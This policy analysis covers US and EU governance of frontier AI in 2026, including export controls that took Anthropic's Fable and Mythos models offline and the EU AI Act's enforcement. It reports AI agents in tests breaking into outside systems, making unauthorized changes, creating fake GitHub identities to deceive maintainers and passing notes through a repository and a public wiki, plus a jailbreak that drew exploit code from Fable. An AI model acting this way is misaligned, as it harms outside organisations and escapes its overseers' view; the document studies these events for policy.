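The office has also tested Chinese open-weight models. Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) lists published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a joint assessment with the UK's AI Security Institute of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities. The audit found no public record of how agencies use the results when they buy AI systems or protect critical infrastructure.

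### An order that rules out a license

President Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models on May 21 but canceled the event. He told reporters he didn't "want to do anything that's going to get in the way" of the American lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. On June 2 he signed a revised version that gives the government up to 30 days with a new model, down from 90 in the earlier draft.

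The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The public could wait longer than 30 days, because that limit covers only the period before the release to these partners.

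The order cites no statute on AI. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or any other approval before release. It also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a developer could not use it to challenge an NSA decision. Just Security argues that the President could not lawfully have created a licensing system by executive order without a statute authorizing it, which is almost certainly right after *West Virginia v. EPA*.

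Supporters saw the order as a modest step. OpenAI already gave trusted cyber defenders early access to some models. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argued that the order would standardize such programs and give the government earlier knowledge of new capabilities. David Sacks, who advises the President on AI, said the order was meant for large jumps in cyber capability, such as Mythos, and not for every new version of a model. The order contains no such limit and leaves the threshold to the NSA.

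*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the executive order rules out licensing while building the benchmark a licensing system would need. Ten days after the President signed the order, the government used a different mechanism to take two models off the market.

### Three days from release to withdrawal

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organizations. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against misuse.

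On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the White House that users could get around those safeguards. Senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, then spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, but the company did not. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) bases its account of these events on officials who spoke anonymously.

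At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. With it, Fable had identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally.

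Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, even Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code. If so, the government withdrew Fable over something people could already do with a model they could download.

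Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the government's letter contained no analysis to compare it with. There are also reasons to take the warning seriously. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and had little to gain from a ban. Fable's safeguards were the main difference between the public version and one that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, so any way around them would naturally have alarmed officials. The Wilson Center reports that, according to people involved in the discussions, Anthropic's leaders had described the system to the White House in March as an "unstoppable weapon".

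The federal government had also helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. According to published accounts, however, the decision resulted from Amazon's report, not from the government's own findings. After the ban, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic.

### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, sent Anthropic an "is informed" notice, a confidential letter telling one company that it now needs a license to export a particular item. The bureau does not have to publish a proposal or take comments before sending one. The 2018 act also exempts export control decisions from the general statute under which courts review agencies, so challengers have only narrower arguments, such as that the bureau exceeded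 its powers or violated the Constitution.

Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds several weaknesses in it. The letter cited a regulation on military intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China. Yet the letter applied to all foreign nationals, whatever their country or occupation, and did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. The letter also cited a provision of the 2018 act that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security.

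It is harder to say whether Anthropic exports anything when its model answers a prompt. Under the rules, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. Fable's users send a question and get text back, without ever receiving source code or the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

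Commerce could reply that a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, known as distillation. But the rules on foreigners in the United States exclude finished software, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct source code from it. The essay concludes that the legal backing for the order was "novel and uncertain".

A Biden-era rule would have provided a somewhat firmer basis by adding model weights to the list of controlled items, but the bureau rescinded it in May 2025. As with the FTC's settlement with Rytr, a new administration gave up a power and later found a use for one like it.

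Export controls also do little to restrict open-weight models, because the rules generally exempt software that has already spread widely. They worked on Fable because Anthropic runs the model on servers it controls and could switch it off.

On June 23 the company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the judges may never decide whether Commerce had the power to impose them.

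### Two releases on the government's terms

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable was available to the public again the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure "alignment" with American interests.

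Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but the filter also rejects harmless requests from programmers more often. The company promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research, but these promises do not bind other developers.

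It also proposed criteria for judging a jailbreak: how much the technique adds to what people can already do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the finding would score low on the first criterion. But neither officials nor the company had an agreed scale when officials had to decide on June 12.

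OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was treated differently. OpenAI had planned an open launch for June 26 but agreed to the government's request to start with a small group of approved customers. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The model became public on July 9, according to *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*.

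The request delayed the launch by 13 days without a letter, statute or court order. OpenAI could have refused, but it had just seen Anthropic decline a similar request and lose two models the same day. The law firm Spencer Fane also notes that violating the export controls could bring criminal penalties. OpenAI was under real pressure to agree, though it might have done so anyway, since it already used staged releases for some cyber tools.

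### A rulebook the public cannot read

The White House finished the framework required by Executive Order 14409 by the August 1 deadline, an official told Semafor. On August 4 it briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies, which agreed to take part. It does not plan to publish the framework, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who heard about the briefing.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but defines neither term clearly. Companies can submit a model for up to 30 days, preferably when it is nearly ready to launch. A mix of officials will run the review, with no single agency in charge. During the review, the companies' employees would reportedly have limited access to the model.

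The framework does not cover open-weight models, and its text explicitly leaves them unrestricted after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Chinese laboratories would have been unlikely to join a voluntary program, since they have no reason to seek Washington's goodwill. But open-weight models catch up with the leading closed models within months, so the review may give defenders little time before a similar capability appears in a model that the government has not reviewed.

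Smaller companies worry that customers might treat a reviewed model as government-approved and avoid the others, which would favor the few companies at the briefing. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that rules meant to protect the public don't work if only technology companies can read them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expected the result to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach.

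Some secrecy is reasonable, since a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the process applies to them. In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) wrote in mid-October that it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. That last question could determine what the UK's AI Security Institute can test.

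### Break-ins during testing

The review would also come too late for the incidents that companies reported that summer. Nolan reports that OpenAI's researchers traced the July break-in at Hugging Face back to early May, when agents testing an unreleased model began leaving one another notes in an internal software repository. The framework did not exist until months later, and even if it had, it would have called for access to a nearly finished model shortly before launch, not to OpenAI's internal tests.

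Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had entered outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A week later Meta became the third large developer with such an incident. The company Irregular had misconfigured a test it ran for Meta, so the model Muse Spark 1.1 gained internet access, broke into another company's service and made unauthorized changes.

Putting a government office in charge of testing doesn't remove the risk that models will take unauthorized actions during tests. The AI Security Institute reported 19 such actions in its own evaluations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards, and the models created fake GitHub identities and deceived real software maintainers.

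The public learned of each case because a company or the institute chose to disclose it, or because a journalist found out. No general federal law required the developers to report the break-ins. LawAI, a legal research organization, says voluntary reports have "proven insufficient" and wants mandatory reporting with a power to investigate. One pending bill would make the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident, but that would help only if developers had to report to Commerce.

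It is also unclear which federal body could have acted. Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but the main federal hacking statute applies to intentional access, so a prosecutor would struggle to use it against a developer whose contractor had misconfigured a test. Commerce was able to stop the use of a released model within hours through export controls, but these are a poor fit for an accident inside a company, where the danger comes from the model's own actions regardless of the nationality of the person running the test.

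### The task force and the accord

On October 4, after meeting leaders of the largest AI companies the week before, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the FTC lead it (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The President said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It had adopted a charter by October 15 (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

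The task force's leaders have limited power over developers. The director of national intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies and regulates no companies. The FTC can sue a developer for deceiving its customers, but it has no general power to hold back a dangerous model. The task force can bring such officials together and settle disputes among them. The August framework seems to need this, since it relies on a mix of unnamed reviewers.

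The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another of the administration's autumn initiatives, has the same limit, because neither an accord nor a task force can give an agency power over developers that Congress has not granted.

### The case for the administration and the case against

The administration's best argument is that it acted quickly. Commerce issued a binding order one day after Jassy's warning, while California's DMV took six days to bar Waymo from freeways and the FCC took 18 days to rule on the fake Biden call. Officials first asked Anthropic to act on its own, and they lifted the controls within three weeks, after the company had improved its safeguards. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities and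 that this had damaged the government's trust. If the jailbreak had turned out to be serious, a month of deliberation would have been far more dangerous than losing access to two models for 18 days.

Many critics accept that the government needs some power of this kind but object to how it decided to act against Anthropic. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in statute.

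Conner, who also wrote the think tank's article, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. He argues that no single step amounts to a license, but that together they let the President set the standards for new models and decide who gets early access and when the public may use them. Criticism has also come from the center-right, where the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the voluntary program had become involuntary. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* goes further and calls the system the worst version of a licensing regime because it is arbitrary and acts only after release.

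"Licensing" is a strong word for what was mainly one order and one request in the same month, followed by a framework that is still voluntary on paper. In some ways the companies would have been better off with an actual license. California's DMV, for example, published its finding against Waymo and told the company what it had to prove to return to the freeways. Anthropic received a letter without details and OpenAI received a request, and neither company had published criteria to meet or an obvious way to appeal.

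Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Some critics suspect that the export controls were another punishment, and the government's secrecy also makes that hard to rule out. The evidence is mixed. Amazon's warning was real, the controls ended quickly, and OpenAI, which was on better terms with the administration, had to delay its own model. But Anthropic got a legal order and OpenAI a request, and without the government's reasoning outsiders cannot tell whether the difference was due to the models, Anthropic's refusal to cooperate or the earlier dispute.

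Commerce acted quickly partly because it faced so few limits, but some limits would not have slowed it down. It could have sent the same letter on June 12 and published its reasons a week later, with the technical details removed. A statute could make such an order expire after a few weeks unless a court or another official reviewed it. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a similar temporary power, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review. The FRONTIER Act would give emergency powers to a civilian office.

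## The EU AI Act: one law for all sectors

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to make a developer restrict a general-purpose model or take it off the European market. The AI Act, which applies across sectors, grants this power explicitly, whereas the US Commerce Department relied on a doubtful reading of export law to do something similar to Anthropic. The UK government decided against a cross-sector law of this kind in 2023.

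A single law for all sectors could be faster than separate sector rules because legislators have to pass it only once. The Act's record on speed is mixed. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under it since August 2025, but the main rules for high-risk uses will not start until December 2027, even though the Commission proposed them first.

### Fifty-two months to a law

In October 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had dropped an experimental hiring tool because it marked down women's résumés. The Commission first moved publicly toward legislation with a white paper on AI in February 2020, and proposed the Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by their purpose. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and impose heavy obligations on "high-risk" ones, such as hiring, credit scoring and the safety functions of medical devices. A company selling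 a high-risk system would have to manage the system's risks, check its training data, keep records and make sure people could oversee it.

A model with no particular purpose did not fit this scheme. National governments had begun discussing general-purpose systems before ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022. A week after its release they agreed on their version of the bill, which left the Commission to work out most of the details for such systems later. The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and added duties for the developers of the underlying models. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding duties that autumn, but negotiators kept such duties in the December deal.

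| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| White paper | February 2020 |
| Proposal | April 2021 |
| Political agreement, including general-purpose models | December 2023 |
| Adoption | June 13, 2024 |
| Entry into force | August 1, 2024 |
| Bans on certain practices apply | February 2, 2025 |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models apply | August 2, 2025 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 |
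| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products apply | August 2, 2028 (originally August 2, 2027) |

The EU AI Act took 52 months to make, less than OSHA takes on average for a standard or NHTSA took for its rear-view camera rule. Of those months, 38 came after the proposal. Either agency needed about that long at the same stage to regulate a single hazard, while EU legislators produced rules for hiring, credit, education, policing and medical devices.

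The duties on general-purpose models arrived sooner than they would have in a separate law, because legislators could add them to a bill that was already well advanced. If the Commission had started a new law when ChatGPT came out, and that law had also taken 52 months, it would have been adopted in March 2027.

However, companies do not have to comply as soon as a law is adopted. A company that sells hiring software in the EU will have no high-risk duties until 93 months after the white paper. OSHA also takes an average of 93 months to issue a final standard, and it often gives employers more time to comply after that.

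### Who oversees what

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. Each of the 27 member states names authorities to oversee high-risk uses, and many choose regulators with experience in the field. Although the Act applies across sectors, its enforcement resembles a hybrid of central and sector regulation.

Ireland, for example, plans to enforce the Act mainly through existing regulators. In February 2026 its government published the outline of a Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill. The Central Bank of Ireland would enforce the Act against financial firms, the Health Products Regulatory Authority would enforce it for medical devices, and other existing bodies would cover their own fields. The government had already named 15 authorities in 2025. The bill would add one new body, the AI Office of Ireland, to coordinate the others and give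 them technical help. Ireland can therefore start with officials who know banks and devices, but the AI Office would have to get 15 authorities to interpret the Act in the same way.

Many countries were much slower. The deadline for naming authorities was August 2, 2025, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Germany missed the deadline, and its cabinet did not approve a bill giving the main role to the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy, until February 2026. The Act's bans had applied for a year by then, but a state without an authority had nobody to enforce them.

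In July 2026 the EU gave its AI Office more work through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The office alone supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and charge it a penalty for each day it fails to comply. National authorities keep control of several sensitive areas, including regulated products, critical infrastructure, and systems from banks and the police, even when the same company developed both the model and the system.

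In the earlier example of the faulty model update, an Irish complaint could therefore go to several authorities. The Health Products Regulatory Authority could examine the hospital's software if it is a medical device, and the Central Bank could examine the bank. If the model's developer also sold the hiring tool, only the AI Office could act against the developer as a supplier. An Irish authority that suspected a violation could ask the office to intervene, but the office would have up to four months to decide whether to do so.

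It is also unclear whether the AI Office could make the developer fix the model. All developers must document their models, but only those with the most powerful models must reduce risks, and these duties concern large-scale dangers. Poor reading of second-language English would probably not count as one. The Act could help the three deployers find out about the flaw, because developers must tell companies that build on their models what those models can and cannot do.

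### Why the high-risk duties slipped

In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, most of which were due to start nine months later. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a deal on May 7, 2026. Parliament approved it on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, and the Council followed on June 29. The amendment entered into force on July 27, six days before the original start date. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first set of formal changes to the Act.

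The final text delays the duties for stand-alone systems, such as hiring and credit software, by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. It delays those for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to August 2, 2028. The EU says it delayed them because technical standards, other guidance and national authorities were late.

The standards matter because the Act's requirements are general. For example, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but a company that sells software for ranking job applicants needs to know what to measure and what result is good enough. The EU leaves such details to CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organizations in which industry experts do much of the work. If a company follows their official standards, regulators presume that it complies with the Act.

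CEN and CENELEC are working on standards in ten areas, and a draft on quality management reached public consultation only in October 2025, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. The paper projected that the standards would be complete in late 2026 at the earliest. It also describes complaints that the process is opaque and that large technology companies can dominate it. The Commission could write its own specifications instead, but those were late as well.

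Unlike OSHA, which has to prove feasibility in advance, the EU adopted its law first and left much of the comparable technical work for later. This sped up adoption but moved part of the delay to a later stage, which the 52 months don't include.

A second problem was that the Act overlapped with existing product law. EU law already regulated the safety of machinery, so a company that made an industrial robot with AI faced two sets of requirements for the same machine. The EU solved this by moving machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules and back to sector regulation. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery law by August 2028. For other products, such as medical devices and toys, the Commission may limit parts of the Act where the sector's own law protects people equally well.

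Banks had a similar complaint. The European Central Bank (ECB) already examines the models that large banks use, including AI. *Europe's new AI Act threatens supervisory 'chaos' for banks*, published soon after negotiators agreed on the Act, reported fears that the ECB and the new AI regulators would fight over who was in charge. The Act reduces this risk by generally making national financial supervisors responsible for enforcing it at banks, and the 2026 amendment keeps many banks' systems out of the AI Office's supervision. But a large bank may still have to explain the same credit model to the ECB as a financial risk and to a national authority as a high-risk AI system.

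Many older systems will be exempt from the high-risk duties even after the new dates. If a company puts a hiring tool on the market before December 2, 2027, it can keep selling it without complying, unless it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to release products just before the deadline. The exemption may not last long for tools built on general-purpose models, because their makers often replace the model, which could count as a significant change. Public authorities that use older high-risk systems have until August 2030 to comply.

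The same amendment also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. Parliament voted for the ban in March 2026, after users of xAI's chatbot Grok created such images, and it took effect on December 2. It applies to companies that design a system for this purpose and to those that fail to take reasonable precautions against obvious misuse. Once a horizontal law exists, legislators can add a narrow ban to it fairly quickly, and in this case they did not need standards organizations to define the harm first.

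### The code of practice

The duties on developers of general-purpose models kept their original dates. Every developer must document its model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, although free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

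These duties were as general as those for high-risk systems, but the Commission asked independent experts to draft a code of practice instead of waiting for CEN and CENELEC. The experts started in September 2024, took comments from nearly 1,000 participants and published the final version on July 10, 2025. That was ten weeks after the Act's deadline and three weeks before the duties began.

The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter gives developers a standard form for describing a model. Under the copyright chapter, developers promise not to get around paywalls when collecting training data and to respect websites' instructions to automated crawlers. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Their developers must decide in advance which risks they will accept, assess each model before release and, in most cases, let outside experts evaluate it.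 They must also report incidents quickly, for example within two days of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were on the code's first list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the list.

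Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must still meet the duties and show the AI Office in some other way that it complies. Signing does not give a developer a legal presumption of compliance, and in July 2026 the EU removed the Commission's power to make the code generally valid for all developers.

The code took less than ten months to write, much less than the high-risk standards, and is much less detailed. Its drafters also had an easier task, because few companies develop general-purpose models and the largest already had their own safety policies. The standards have to suit thousands of companies that make products as different as exam software and lifts.

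### What the AI Office has done since August

For the first year, developers had duties that the Commission could not enforce. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach that year as very cooperative.

The office now has four main powers over developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, get access to a model and test it, order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It cannot require a license before a model is released, unlike a nuclear regulator, which requires one before a company builds a reactor. The office usually talks to the developer before ordering changes, and it can make the developer's own promises binding (Cornelißen,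 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On August 24, the office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 developers, with questions about safety, copyright and transparency. The requests went mainly to companies not already in informal talks with the office, and the Commission did not disclose whether OpenAI or Anthropic received one.

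The break-ins during model testing gave the AI Office its first serious case. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. On September 5 OpenAI admitted that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki, but a spokesman would not say when. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about it for weeks, and the Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

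On September 11 the spokesman, Thomas Regnier, warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In October the AI Office asked both companies for more information about the break-ins, and in early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers on December 6 and that the investigations could open before the end of the month.

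The AI Office therefore needed about two months after it gained its powers to question the two companies about a break-in that was already public, and another two to prepare a formal case. Commerce stopped Anthropic's models within a day of Amazon's warning. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the EU, because its procedure gives a company a chance to respond and the Commission must defend its decisions in court. The break-ins were also over, so a delay of a few weeks did less harm than it would have during an attack. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that critics had objected to the pace and resources of enforcement by early October, and with 36 evaluators the office could not investigate many such cases at once.

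| | High-risk uses | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard known | By October 2018, for biased hiring software | By late 2022 |
| Authorities' first public step | White paper, February 2020 | Governments' version of the bill, December 2022 |
| Binding measure | Adopted June 2024; duties start December 2027 and August 2028 | Adopted June 2024; duties started August 2025 |
| What changed later | Postponed and narrowed, July 2026 | Commission gained enforcement powers, August 2026 |
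| Power over the AI's developer | Yes, if it sells the high-risk system | Yes, held by the Commission |

### Should a law regulate models or uses?

The Act regulates both, but some scholars think rules for models are mostly a mistake. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that such rules tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

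The argument starts with older, task-specific AI. Software that screens job applicants, borrowers or tenants makes decisions about people, so legislators can write common rules on discrimination and explanations. A general-purpose model can do the same work, but it can also write children's stories, draft contracts and produce code. The stories may be unsuitable for children, the contracts may cite invented cases, and the code may have security holes. These uses have no common purpose, so a rule for the model itself has to leave out the details that make each one risky. Legislators are left with technical features, such as size or computing power, that are easy to measure but often have little to do with the harm.

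An evaluator can test a credit model by comparing its predictions with which borrowers repaid, but a general-purpose model has no single task to check, and its behavior changes when another company adjusts it or gives it different instructions. Wang and colleagues therefore expect tests before release to miss harms that arise only when a model is used in a particular setting.

Technical limits also go out of date and encourage companies to work around them. A computing threshold can miss a small model that spreads misinformation and catch a harmless climate model. Wang and colleagues point to EU law on genetically modified crops, which targeted one laboratory technique. Seed companies turned instead to radiation and chemicals that change a plant's genes at random, with results that may be just as risky.

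A developer could complete every form in the AI Act's transparency chapter, and a hospital using its model could still get patient summaries that leave out symptoms. The Act also presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is crude, but the Commission can change it without a new law and can also designate a model that falls below it.

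But the argument assumes that the harm comes from how a model is used, and the break-ins of 2026 happened in tests. No hospital, bank or employer had deployed the models for a task, so a regulator of uses would have had only the developer to regulate. A thief who copies a model's weights from the developer's servers also causes a problem before anyone uses the model in a product. These risks depend on what the model can do and how the developer contains it.

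Wang and colleagues would accept rules based on a model's technical features if three conditions hold: rules on uses are impractical, the danger is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the harm. The break-ins clearly meet the first condition and show that the danger is plausible, although the damage so far has been limited. Supporters of rules for models and supporters of rules for uses could therefore agree on special duties for the few most capable models, while still disagreeing about whether every general-purpose model needs a documentation form.

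It is harder to show that the benefits outweigh the harm. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code, and its safety duties had applied for almost a year when their models broke into other organizations' systems. Supporters of the Act can reply that the Commission could not enforce those duties until August 2026. Possible fines may make developers more careful, but four months of enforcement is too little to tell.

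The Act may also be weak on research and testing before a model goes on the market, where rules for models are easiest to defend. It excludes this work, except for testing in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that an accident during an internal test falls outside the law. The Commission could answer that an agent inside another company's servers is operating in the real world, and it may have to make that argument in its first formal case.

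## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model for a single AI regulator

The EU's AI Office can order a developer to withdraw a model, but developers don't need its permission to release one. Some American politicians and scholars want a single federal agency that would go further and license the most capable models before release. One precedent they cite is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's civilian reactors.

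### The case for one agency

Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them work for developers. If the FDA, OSHA and the bank supervisors each tried to hire a team, they would compete with one another as well as with companies that pay far more. A single agency could keep its experts together and lend them to other regulators. It would also have power over developers, whom most sector regulators can regulate only if they sell a product in that sector, such as a medical device or a car. Developers would report break-ins like those of summer 2026 to one office, which could compare them. If models needed the agency's approval before release, it could block dangerous ones.

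Calls for a federal AI regulator go back to at least 2016, when the lawyer Matthew Scherer proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Companies could still sell uncertified systems but would be liable for any harm, even if they had been careful. A year later Andrew Tutt, another lawyer, called for an "FDA for algorithms" that would approve the more dangerous ones before sale. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate committee for an agency that could license the most capable models and revoke the licenses. That summer Markus Anderljung and colleagues discussed licensing as one way to enforce safety standards for frontier models.

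*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers requiring approval at three points: before a developer trains a model, before it publishes the weights and before it sells online access. The paper borrows from the practices of three agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design separately from its production. The FDA deals with drug companies at every stage, from early research to monitoring after sale. The NRC makes companies build protection against accidents into the reactor, and the equivalent for AI could be keeping a model off the internet while it is being tested. A license required only for releases would have come too late to prevent the break-ins, which happened during testing.

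Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, made the comparison in 2026, when he told the Bucks County Beacon, a Pennsylvania news site, that electricity has the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), nuclear energy has the NRC and aviation has the FAA. He wanted an AI agency "stronger than the innovation and safety division of commerce", meaning CAISI, with safety standards and checks on surveillance. Khanna calls himself an "AI democratist", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Silicon Valley Progressive Democrat Calls for ‘New Social Contract’ for AI* (2026). He sees the agency as a way to let the public set the rules, as well as a place for experts.

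Another Silicon Valley Democrat, Sam Liccardo, has published the opposite view on his website. *AI doesn't need a regulator, it needs a referee* proposes that CAISI determine the industry's best practices, and that developers who meet them be protected from state lawsuits over the risks those practices address. CAISI would raise the standard as companies improved their models' safety. The article argues that this would suit a fast-moving technology better than a fixed standard. But a developer could ignore the standard and release its model anyway if it was willing to face the lawsuits.

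### What the NRC licenses

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors, but only with a federal license. At first the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Congress split the commission, and the NRC took over regulation in 1975. It licenses reactors, nuclear fuel and the radioactive materials that hospitals and factories use. It also stations inspectors at every nuclear plant, and companies must report serious events to it within hours.

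Under the original procedure, a company needs one permit to build a reactor and a second license to run it. Since 1989, companies have been able to apply for both at once, and manufacturers can get a standard design certified in advance.

NRC reviews have generally taken years. Southern Company applied for a combined license for two reactors at its Vogtle plant in Georgia in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. NuScale submitted its design for a small reactor at the end of 2016, and the NRC's engineers finished their safety review in August 2020. But the NRC certifies designs by issuing a rule, which requires notice and comment, so NuScale did not receive certification until January 2023. In January 2022, the NRC turned down an application from the start-up Oklo after almost two years because the company had not supplied enough information.

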